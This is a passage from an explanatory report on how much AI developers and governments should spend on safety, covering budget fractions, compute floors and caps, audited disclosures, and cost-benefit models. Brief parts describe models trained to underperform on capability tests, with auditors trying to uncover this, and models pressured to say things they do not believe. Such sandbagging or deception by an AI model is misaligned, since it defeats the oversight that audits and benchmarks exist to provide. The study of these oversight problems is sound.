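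The 1 to 3 percent figure is good evidence that few researchers worldwide write about safety, but weak evidence of how much any developer spends on it.

### The case for a fixed fraction

Researchers can propose a fixed fraction without estimating the probability of disaster. Someone who puts the risk of losing control of AI at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 could both endorse spending a third of research budgets on safety, though the second would probably think it excessive. Informed people do disagree by that much, so this may help explain how 25 researchers from several countries and disciplines agreed on a number.

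Safety spending set at a third of the research budget would also double whenever that budget doubled, whereas OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for a fixed amount.

The proposal also treats competitors alike. Bengio and colleagues warn that without breakthroughs in safety, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind rivals who accept more risk. If every developer spent the same fraction of its budget on safety, none would lose ground to the others by doing so. This argument supports making the proposal a binding rule, because a company that adopted it alone would have a third less to spend on capabilities than a rival with the same budget that spent nothing on safety.

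### What a fixed fraction misses

The proposed fraction is the same however dangerous a company's models are. Suppose two companies each spend $3 billion a year on AI research. One builds models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the other builds models that recommend songs. Under the proposal, both would spend $1 billion a year on safety, which is almost certainly too much for the company that recommends songs. Nobody knows whether it would be enough for the company whose models could help make a weapon.

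The obligation can also shrink while the danger stays the same. If the first company released its model and then halved its research budget, it would owe only $500 million, even though its customers would still be using the model.

Bengio and colleagues have a partial reply, because they never proposed the third as a complete standard. They also want developers to make safety cases and governments to be ready to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear. Under their whole plan, a company that had spent a third of its AI research budget on safety but couldn't show that its model was safe would still have to stop. The objection therefore applies mainly to people who quote the fraction without the rest of the plan.

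### Relabelling and "safetywashing"

Relabelling is a harder problem. A developer with 6 units of safety research and 94 units of other research could reach a third by raising safety research to 47 units, nearly eight times as much, or by cutting other research to 12. It could also reclassify about 27 of the 94 units as safety without changing its work. That is 29 percent of its other research, which is a lot, but the nine areas on the list are broad enough that the developer could argue much of it counts as safety.

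Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to tell safety research from capabilities research. They say that using more computing power to train bigger models can advance capabilities, but isn't enough to solve the problems on their list. By that test, a developer doesn't need a safety budget to solve a problem that shrinks whenever models get bigger.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues applied a similar test to the benchmarks that researchers use to measure progress on safety. For dozens of language models, they combined each model's results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score. Many of the benchmarks tracked it closely, including TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer could therefore train a larger model in the ordinary way, see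 its truthfulness score rise and report this as progress on safety. But on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse on safety because they knew more.

The finding means that truthfulness scores can't show what a safety budget has achieved, although a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is still better for its users. The models in the study are now old, but later work supports the main point. In 2025 Ren and other colleagues published MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy. They asked models neutral questions to find out what the models believed, then pressured them to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so progress on honesty, at least by this measure, would have to come from work aimed at it.

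Even if research is labelled honestly, the proposal faces a difficulty because some research improves both safety and capability. Gan modelled a regulator who must set a constant safety share before knowing how well safety research works. Among the rules Gan tested, the regulator lost little by committing early as long as safety work didn't also advance capability. When it did, the cost of a given share changed, and the regulator had more to gain from learning how well safety research works before committing. Spending a third on safety research would be a different policy depending on whether that research also speeds up capabilities, even if the accounts listed it under the same heading.

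### How much money the field can absorb

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's training compute in 2025 at $4.1 billion. A third of that is about $1.4 billion, while safety's share would be about $250 million at the 6 percent that Anthropic measured in 2026. Raising the share to a third at this one company would add about $1.1 billion a year, or nearly $1.9 million for each of the world's roughly 600 technical AI safety researchers in 2025.

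Adding safety staff is harder than adding money. A third of the 11,000 employees in Olson's count would be about 3,700 people, ten times as many as work on safety there now. The technical safety field grew by about 21 percent a year up to 2025, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take 12 years. This calculation overstates the problem somewhat, because the proposal is for a third of research spending and many of those employees don't do research.

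The developers also already employ many suitable people on their capability teams. Someone who knows how to train a frontier model can learn to test one for deception much faster than a newcomer who has to learn both. Moving these people to safety work would slow capability research, which many supporters of the proposal would count as a benefit.

Developers could also spend much of the money on chips, though with diminishing returns. In Gan's starting case, a developer uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research and 50 percent for capability research. Giving safety a third of this research compute would raise its share to about 18 percent of all compute. By the illustrative formula given earlier, learning about safety would then go 46 percent faster with nearly four times the compute. Capability research would slow by about 14 percent, because its pace in the model depends on the square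 root of the compute it gets. Whether that is a good trade depends on how dangerous the next models are, which the one-third figure doesn't measure.

A developer that had to raise safety spending to a third of its AI research budget within a year would probably waste some of the money and relabel a good deal of other work as safety research. That is a reason to phase in the increase over several years, but a poor argument for staying at 6 percent. Nobody has shown that safety research couldn't use more than that, and OpenAI's Superalignment team received far fewer chips than it had expected and ran short.

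The risk of waste is smaller for public funders. Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments could offer prizes as well as grants, or use advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a future product if it meets an agreed standard. Prizes and advance market commitments pay only for results, so the government keeps its money if researchers fail.

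## A required minimum share of compute for safety

A company that promises a third of its research budget to safety can keep much of that promise by relabelling projects. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a rule that would be harder to satisfy that way. The US government would set minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, auditors would check them, and safety research would count only if the company published it.

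The proposal followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the government to support tools for "pacing" AI, which means delaying systems above a given level of capability. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause because pacing can speed development up as well as slow it down. Leicht also complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one. The AI Futures Project spent about a week on its proposals and calls them tentative, but they are specific enough to debate.

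### Seventy percent for customers and 25 for safety

Under the compute rule, a developer would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The developer could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to nonprofit safety groups.

The customer floor exists because companies need another use for chips taken away from capability research, and serving customers earns money. A floor of 100 percent would stop every company from training anything, which would amount to a pause. The group suggests such a pause as a stopgap while the government prepares something better.

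The developer in Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure uses 19 percent of its compute for customers and 64 percent for capability research. A developer like that would have to nearly quadruple the customers' share and cut capability research to about a thirteenth of its current level. Customers might not want that much inference. Gan points out that proposals of this kind assume the demand exists, and cites Anthropic's statement that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. But Anthropic had far less compute to sell than it would under a 70 percent floor.

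The customer floor also has obvious loopholes. A developer could sell inference to an outside firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. Or it could train its next model on the logs of its customers' conversations. The group would therefore make developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that inference sold to customers went to customers. The group thinks that whistleblower protection might be enough without auditors if the penalties were harsh enough.

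The minimum share of compute for safety would start at about 5 percent. The group says this would do no harm even if companies effectively used all of that compute for capabilities. Anthropic would have to change little except to publish the work. It was measured as using 6 percent of its research compute for safety, which is between 3 and 5 percent of its total compute. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the compute was producing safety progress without much capability progress, and then raise the minimum to 25 percent.

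The group wants the government to try a floor of 5 to 20 percent now, so that the full version is ready when companies reach what the group calls Automated Coder. This is the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. The members' median forecasts for reaching it range from 2027 to 2030.

### Why publication replaces a definition of safety

If a regulator has to decide whether each project is safety or capability research, it will lose most arguments with the company, which knows far more about the project. The publication rule avoids this by changing what a company gains from cheating.

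Suppose a developer uses chips from its safety allocation to find a better way to train models. Normally it would keep the method secret to gain an advantage over its rivals. Under the publication rule, it would pay for the chips and every competitor would get the method for free. The company would do better to use those chips for work it doesn't mind sharing. The auditor only has to check that the company published what it did, which is much easier than deciding what the work was really for.

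The rule can also damage safety research. To study how the newest model behaves, researchers often need the code and algorithms that the company most wants to hide. If they had to publish everything, the company might give them older or simpler systems, and they would learn less about the newest model. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code by prior approval, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability progress was still disclosed.

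The incentive is probably weaker for a company that is well ahead, because it can start using a new training method months before its rivals read the paper and rebuild the software. Some safety work, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon, is also dangerous to publish in full. But auditors would have a manageable number of these exceptions to judge, instead of every project in the company.

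The group mentions one serious alternative to its own proposal. Auditors could confirm that the work is safety research, estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability insights in it, and adjust the minimum share accordingly. Companies could then keep their secrets, but auditors would have to make the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

### Audited disclosures of compute

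Someone would have to measure whatever shares a government chose. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any rule for slowing AI down needs the same measurement, even a rule that never mentions compute. For example, if the government banned companies from using their newest models for research, a company could still do so using chips the auditors didn't know about. Auditors therefore have to confirm that the chips they know about are doing what the company reports, and that there are no others.

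Larsen and Dean worked out a procedure for the group's plan of November 2026. The procedure begins with a log of every job that runs on the company's chips. If a researcher runs an experiment on 500 chips for two days, the log records 24,000 chip-hours, along with the researcher's name, the type of chip, the dates, the code and the datasets. For work done by a trained model, the entry also lists the model, the number of tokens it processed (the fragments of text that models read and write), and whether the results feed into training. The log includes transcripts only where the company is allowed to keep them.

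The company then uses both AI classifiers and people to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. A new chip does much more in an hour than an old one, so the company converts all the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. It also estimates how much capacity stood idle, including spares and newly delivered racks.

Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the resulting percentages, along with its method, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects it counted as non-capability work, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. A company that had counted a large training run as safety work would therefore have a fair chance of having to describe it publicly. Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

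Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements are punished. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, and later moving to financial disclosures, where misreporting carries real liability. Chief executives and boards tend to have a number checked if they are liable for it. Larsen and Dean still think that companies could game the disclosures, especially if permission to build stronger models depended on them, and that auditors would need more than the basic procedure.

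The plan's second half moves compute out of capability research. In the plan's example, capability work falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute, counting the customer traffic that the company trains on. Serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, while research with little effect on capabilities and classifiers that watch for misuse each rise from 4 to 11 percent. This is a milder shift than the 70/25 rule, and safety research gets less than half as much compute as it would under that rule. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

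### What counts as capability work

The November plan drops the publication rule and goes back to classifying projects. It caps capability compute instead of setting a floor on safety compute, so the auditor has to decide whether a project helps capabilities rather than whether it is good enough to count as safety research. The auditor can count doubtful cases against the company.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three tests for a definition. First, restricting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially. Second, the restriction should still do so when companies rename or rearrange their projects to escape it. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

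A very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capability work, passes all three. Westover and Sheffield reject it because it would leave companies no compute for making models safer, and because they want the public to have access to the models, which spreads power and knowledge of what AI can do. They therefore let companies exclude what they call narrow safety activities and narrow product development, but would consider dropping one or both exclusions if auditors couldn't apply them reliably.

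They would also rather count harmless work as capability work than let real capability work count as safety work. They don't much care how the definition treats projects that use little compute, because those projects could continue under either label. For example, a researcher could still spend a month reading a model's transcripts for signs of deception, however the auditors classified the work.

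Defining capability research too broadly hurts work that makes models both safer and more capable. Suppose a team finds that training a model to check its own reasoning makes it more honest and better at mathematics. Larsen and Dean would count that as capability research, because they count any work that improves capabilities. Under a 20 percent cap, the team would compete for chips with the company's largest training runs and might well lose. Under the August proposal, it could have used the safety allocation as long as it published the results. The cap is harder to cheat, but the publication rule makes it easier to get compute for this kind of research, which may be common.

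### A share that rises with capability

Unlike the one-third proposal, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 19 November 2026, would tie the share to how capable the models are. Companies would commit 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time their models scored 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one number, and more as the scores rose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

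The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where ptd puts safety at 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. The 205 comes from comparing Chernobyl, which the proposal says did $700 billion in damage, with the worst attack using AI so far, a 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which it puts at $3 billion to $6 billion. The proposal treats every 5 points on the index as a doubling of the danger. Going from 169 to 205 points therefore means about seven doublings, or nearly 150 times the danger. That would turn the Binance theft into a loss of roughly $440 billion to $880 billion, so an AI disaster at 205 points could be about as bad as Chernobyl.

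The author calls the doubling rule heavily simplified and inaccurate. It extrapolates from a past relationship between index points and the length of tasks that models can complete, and longer tasks don't have to mean proportionally larger disasters. Even if the danger did grow in proportion, the cost of a reactor doesn't show what share of an AI company's chips would contain it. The trigger is a better idea than the number because it would make safety spending grow with capability, as the Asilomar principles seem to require, without anyone having to agree on the probability of a catastrophe.

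A company could still train its models to underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project, which wants regulators to use a similar index to adjust the floors it proposes, thinks auditors could usually detect this. The auditors could train the model further on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and have AI auditors search the company's work for signs that it had taught the model to underperform.

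A trigger of 205 points also comes very late. ptd cites a forecast that AI will outperform the best human experts at about 210, and admits that requiring 25 percent for safety just before then "seems like a bad joke" compared with the plans to cap research compute below 20 percent. ptd defends the proposal on the grounds that companies might agree to it and that it would set a precedent.

### Gan's model of a safety share

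No developer works under a compute floor, so estimates of what a larger safety share would achieve come from models. Gan models one developer during a takeoff period, from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The developer starts with the split given earlier (50 percent of compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers). If it never changes this split, which Gan calls full speed, the period lasts 18 months. Total compute doubles every six months, and by the end the stronger models make capability research ten times as fast for the same compute.

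The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The danger in each month is

danger = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk from running models at the current level for a month, k is the risk from each step up in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress adds more months of h but leaves the total of k the same, because the developer still goes through the same steps. Safety research adds to S, which reduces all later risk. At the 5 percent share, a month of research reduces it by about 8 percent. If H is the risk added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

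The model's risk levels and the effectiveness of safety research are both assumptions. Gan took a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and also tried 25 percent and lower figures. Gan set the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project had used 40 percent for a whole regime of safety cases, and Gan chose to apply it to a pause.

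A regulator in the model tries to minimise the risk without taking more than 11.5 percent of the value customers would have received during the takeoff period, or delaying any capability by more than 12 months. Compute has diminishing returns for customers (its value grows as the square root of the amount), so cutting their share from 45 to 35.2 percent takes away 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of its value. The safety share can then rise to 14.8 percent for the whole period. For the same loss of value, the regulator can instead give safety more than a third of all compute at first and let the share fall back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability.

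| Safety share of all compute | Risk if full speed means 75% | Risk if full speed means 25% | Risk if full speed means 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent throughout (full speed) | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| 14.8 percent throughout | 58% | 16% | 6% |
| Over a third at first, falling to 5 percent | 51% | 14% | 5% |

The uneven schedule removes the same proportion of the total danger H in every column, about 49 percent, because Gan assumed equally effective safety research each time. With less effective research, the gains shrink. If a 12-month pause would reduce the risk only to 50 percent instead of 40, the uneven schedule leaves a risk of 58 percent. In a harsher test, Gan made safety research a quarter as productive and left the underlying dangers unchanged. The risk at full speed was then 98 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowered it to 97. The model therefore shows how much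 a large safety share could achieve if safety research works about as well as the AI Futures Project's example implies, but it can't show that such a share would work.

Gan did not test the 70/25 rule, but the model's timing equation gives a rough idea of how far it would slow a developer:

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 / √(x / 50%)

where x is the share of compute in capability research and T is the length of the takeoff period in months. At 50 percent, T is 18 months. At the 5 percent that the rule allows, T is 33 months. The AI Futures Project assumes, however, that the safety compute would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of capability compute. That makes x effectively 10 percent, and T about 28 months.

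Under the learning formula given earlier, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent speeds up safety learning by 62 percent. The developer would also have 28 months to learn instead of 18, or 57 percent longer. Together, the faster learning and the extra time give about two and a half times as much safety knowledge by the end. The extra time contributes nearly as much as the extra compute, so a safety floor without the customer floor would miss much of the benefit.

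### Early or late

In the model, safety compute does more good early because the knowledge gained in one month reduces the danger in every later month. Knowledge gained in the last month has almost no effect. Customers also lose less when the compute is taken early, because the AI systems are weaker and the company has fewer chips. They lose much less if a tenth of the chips is taken in month 1 than in month 15, when there are about five times as many chips and each does more useful work.

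This counts against schedules that raise the share as capability grows. Gan's takeoff period ends at the milestone that ptd puts at 210 points, so a 25 percent share that arrived at 205 would come after most of the danger had passed. The AI Futures Project's gradual start is easier to defend. If its trials at 5 to 20 percent took place before Automated Coder, the full 25 percent could be in force when the takeoff began.

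But the group also argues for waiting, because it thinks time is most valuable late in the takeoff, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research. It counts this as a drawback of its own compute floors, since a constant percentage slows progress mostly at lower levels of capability. The same happens in Gan's model, because a slowed developer reaches the later levels when chips are more plentiful.

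The disagreement is about how fast safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. In the main version of Gan's model, stronger AI makes capability research ten times as productive but safety research no more productive. That is a strange combination if AI systems do both kinds of work. For late spending to be better than early spending, safety research would have to become at least about three times as productive over the period, and even that might not be enough. A tenfold improvement would exceed that minimum. The case for spending early therefore looks good if safety research continues to depend on people, but much less certain if AI systems take it over.

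### Whose compute to take

Extra safety compute can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each capability level but also exposes the company to the risks of its current level for longer. In the main version of the model, taking a percentage point of compute from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than taking it from customers, and delays the end of the takeoff by about three days.

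Those three days of delay hurt customers more if they gain many chips when the takeoff ends. The developer then no longer needs chips for capability research. If it can turn them all over to customers, the customers' share jumps from 45 to 95 percent, and each day of delay postpones a large improvement. In that case, taking the safety compute from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, or nobody wants to buy that much compute, the customers' share stays at 45 percent and delay does little harm, so capability research should give up compute as well. The break-even point is a customer share of about 64 percent after the takeoff.

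The best source of extra safety compute depends on how much of its compute a company already puts into research. When research takes up most of it, moving one percentage point to safety barely slows the research. Above a research share of about 64 percent, the company loses less in every case by taking compute from capability research than from customers. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending goes to uses other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from slowing capability work, not from customers who already can't get as much as they want. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal work, so the true research share could be below 64 percent. OpenAI's research share was about half in 2025, according to an estimate Gan cites, and at that level the best source depends on what happens to the chips afterwards.

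Whether compute for safety should come from capability research or from customers also depends on how quickly extra compute loses value to customers as they get more of it. Gan assumes that its total value to them grows with the square root of the amount. If returns diminished much faster, the compute should always come from capability research, and if they diminished much more slowly, it should always come from customers. Gan presents the square root as a choice, not an estimate, so a regulator shouldn't rely on the 64 percent figures.

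For a modest sacrifice, the timing of safety compute matters more than its source. If the regulator gives up 11.5 percent of customer value, moving safety compute to the early months cuts the risk by 6.7 percentage points compared with a constant share. Also allowing cuts to capability research reduces the risk by at most another 0.9 points. If the regulator will give up more than about 30 percent of customer value, capability research becomes the better source, even if customers could use every chip it frees. The 70/25 rule protects customers and takes almost everything from capability research, so it suits a government willing to make a large sacrifice better than one looking for a small first step.

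### Setting the share in advance

As noted earlier, Gan found that a regulator loses little by fixing a share in advance, unless safety work also advances capability. Gan tested this with 13 possible versions of safety research. In some, the research was less productive; in others, its findings lost half their value by the end; and in others, the danger continued after the takeoff. For each version, Gan compared one constant share, fixed in advance, with the best constant share a regulator could choose if it knew which version was true.

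In the ten versions where safety work does nothing for capability, the fixed share came within 0.3 of a percentage point of the informed choice. The regulator can work out in advance how much customers would lose under each share and how long it would delay progress, because neither depends on how well safety research works. The best share among those with acceptable losses and delay also stays nearly the same. If safety research is weak, the risk is higher whatever the regulator does, but there is little reason to pick a different share. A share that starts high and falls would still do better than any constant one.

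The results are worse when a unit of safety compute also advances capability one-fifth as much as a unit of capability compute does. Moving compute to safety then delays progress less and takes less from customers, so the regulator could have required a larger safety share but didn't know this. With the smallest budget and chips that can all go to customers, the fixed share leaves the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than the informed choice would.

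The AI Futures Project assumes a spillover of one fifth for its own 25 percent floor. Publication would discourage companies from seeking such spillovers, but honest safety research would still produce them. A law that sets a constant share should therefore let the regulator change it once auditors have measured how much safety work speeds up capability. That measurement would be more useful than an early judgment about whether safety research is succeeding.

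### The objection from foreign competition

A minimum that applied to every American developer wouldn't apply to developers in China. If American companies cut capability research to 5 percent of their compute and Chinese companies didn't follow, the most capable models might soon come from companies not subject to the minimum.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. But it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American work. They use algorithms discovered in the United States and train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation). Slower American progress would give them less to copy. If China came close to overtaking the United States, the United States could speed up again.

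The group adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China could steal it almost at once. Slowing down while improving security might leave the United States with a larger effective lead. China might also follow, since it has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI, and a working American system would be a head start on an international agreement.

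The risk of theft also affects the choice of rule. Lifland argues that if the government delayed only large training runs, companies would keep improving their algorithms. The unused improvements would accumulate, and China could steal them. A limit on all capability compute also slows progress on algorithms. Publishing safety research does help foreign developers, but if it makes their models safer, that is mostly a benefit. The group would not want the United States to publish all its AI research unilaterally.

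This is a good reply for a slowdown of less than a year, provided the group's estimate of the lead is right. By Gan's timing equation, the 70/25 rule would delay the end of the takeoff by about 10 months if safety work spills over into capability. If it doesn't, the delay would be 15 months, longer than the year China would need. Gan limits delays to 12 months for the same reason, but doesn't model how the rival would respond.

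The promise to speed up again is the weakest part of the reply. China would be most likely to catch up late in the slowdown, when American models were most capable and when the group itself thinks haste is most dangerous. Slowing down early and then racing through the final months would be the wrong order. The group accepts that the United States can gain only about a year by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

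## Charles Jones's estimate of what society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses risk-proportional budgeting, which sets safety spending by the expected loss it prevents. None of the proposed shares of 20, 25 or 33 percent was calculated this way.

Jones begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of its GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid the disease, and Jones treats that lost output as what the country spent to limit deaths. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least 0.3 percent, so a similar sacrifice might make sense.

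Jones admits that the comparison with Covid is loose. The pandemic was short, nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount to give up, and 1.3 million Americans died despite the sacrifice. He uses the comparison mainly to show that a rich country will accept a large economic loss to avoid a small chance of death.

### Putting a price on a small risk

The rest of the argument depends on the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments estimate it either by asking people what they would pay to avoid a small risk, or by looking at what people already pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. Suppose a job carries an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more than a safe one. Ten thousand such workers would together receive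 an extra $10 million for one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000, so people should be willing to give up more than a year's output to eliminate a 1 percent risk. Spread over one or two decades, that comes to roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year. But no amount of money would eliminate the risk, so the budget should also depend on how much the spending reduces it.

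### The rule

In Jones's model, a society has an income y. It spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period there is a single chance, δ(x), that everyone dies, and δ(x) falls as x rises. The society chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction people get from consuming c, V is the value of the rest of their lives if they survive, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. At the best level of spending, one more dollar costs as much satisfaction today as it adds in expected future life:

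u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the satisfaction from the last dollar consumed, and −δ′(x) is the amount by which one more dollar lowers the risk. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives the rule:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The share of income spent on safety is s, so the left side is safety spending divided by consumption. On the right, δ is the risk, v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, and η is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.

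Jones first tries numbers that he considers low. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, and $10 million is about 180 times that. If the risk is 1 percent and the effectiveness is 0.01, then

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and society should spend about 1.8 percent of its income on safety.

### The full results

The effectiveness of 0.01 is only a placeholder, because in the full model effectiveness depends on how much society has already spent. Jones assumes that no amount of money could remove more than half of the 1 percent risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 percent. The model's other assumptions are that the danger arrives after ten years and that people place no value on future generations. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also changed the assumptions one at a time.

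| Assumption | Recommended spending per year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
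| Value of a statistical life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The increase from 1.8 to 15.8 percent comes entirely from higher effectiveness. At the baseline optimum, η is 0.275, more than 27 times the placeholder, while the remaining risk and the relative value of life are both lower than in the simple case. More effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget. If a year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50, society should spend less, because it removes most of that risk sooner.

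Since nobody knows the right values for the model's inputs, Jones ran it 10 million times with random ones. He drew the initial risk from between 0 and 2 percent, the value of life from between $5 million and $15 million, and the other inputs from similarly wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

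### When the model recommends spending nothing

Society should spend nothing if even the first dollar costs more than the risk it removes is worth. In Jones's model, that happens approximately when

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove and T is the number of years until the danger arrives. W is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At baseline W is 0.6. A person's life is worth about 120 years of consumption by the time the danger arrives, after discounting, and the removable risk is half of 1 percent. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile.

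If the risk is half as large and a year's GDP removes only 20 percent of the removable risk, W falls to 0.3, the product is 0.2 × 10 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the best budget is zero. Either change alone would leave the product above 1. A large enough change in one input can also bring the best budget to zero, such as a risk of 0.1 percent or spending that is one-fifth as effective as at baseline.

### A mistake about the ten years

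The T in that formula shouldn't be there. Ten years of spending removes more risk than one year, but it also costs ten times as much. In his model, Jones includes all ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year when he weighs the cost against the value of a life.

A simple calculation confirms the problem. At baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but it costs about $85,000 per person, more than three times as much. Yet the model's optimal spending is more than a year and a half's GDP. Jones avoids the mistake in his introduction, where he spreads the $100,000 over one or two decades.

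Without T, the baseline product is 0.3 instead of 3, and the recommended budget is zero. Most of the 10 million runs would also give zero, because Jones drew no risk above 2 percent. The 1.8 percent in the simple case is a share of one year's income, or about 0.18 percent a year if society spreads it over ten years.

The model still justifies large budgets, but only if the risk is larger. It uses the value of life and the initial risk only as a product, which is why halving either one gives 8.3 percent in the table. Counting the full cost has the same effect as making the risk a tenth as large, so 15.8 percent is the right answer for a risk of 10 percent, and 8.3 percent for a risk of 5 percent. In the exact solution, spending is worthwhile only once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent,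 depending on the wording of the question. People who accept those estimates can keep his conclusion, but a 1 percent risk is no longer enough to support it.

Jones's conclusion that society should spend nothing at a 1 percent risk also depends on his pessimism about how much spending can reduce the risk. Under his assumptions, the first $310 billion, about 1 percent of US GDP, would lower a 1 percent risk only to about 0.997 percent. If some precautions reduce risk by much more per dollar, society should pay for them even when the risk is small.

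### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic about what spending can achieve. They estimate that an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying over a decade in a catastrophe caused by nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. They propose precautions costing less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go to defences against pandemics, such as vaccines, protective equipment and a network to detect new germs in waste water. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion.

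Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Even if the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounted at 7 percent a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion, well above the cost. With the assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefit would be more than 20 times the cost.

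The calculation leaves out people in other countries, and about 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. This matters because a well-known argument for preventing extinction relies on longtermism, the view that it is especially important to make humanity's distant future go well. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a tiny reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice today. Shulman and Thornley think voters in a democracy would never accept that. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem because people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them.

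The weak point in their argument is the assumption that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by imagining a thousand worlds that fit the evidence as well as ours does, and suggesting that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This makes the guess easier to picture but isn't evidence for it. Per dollar, they assume more than twenty times as much risk reduction as Jones does at baseline. The AI part of the package costs little enough that a much smaller reduction would justify it. At their prices, $10 billion for AI safety would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

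### How much rests on guesses

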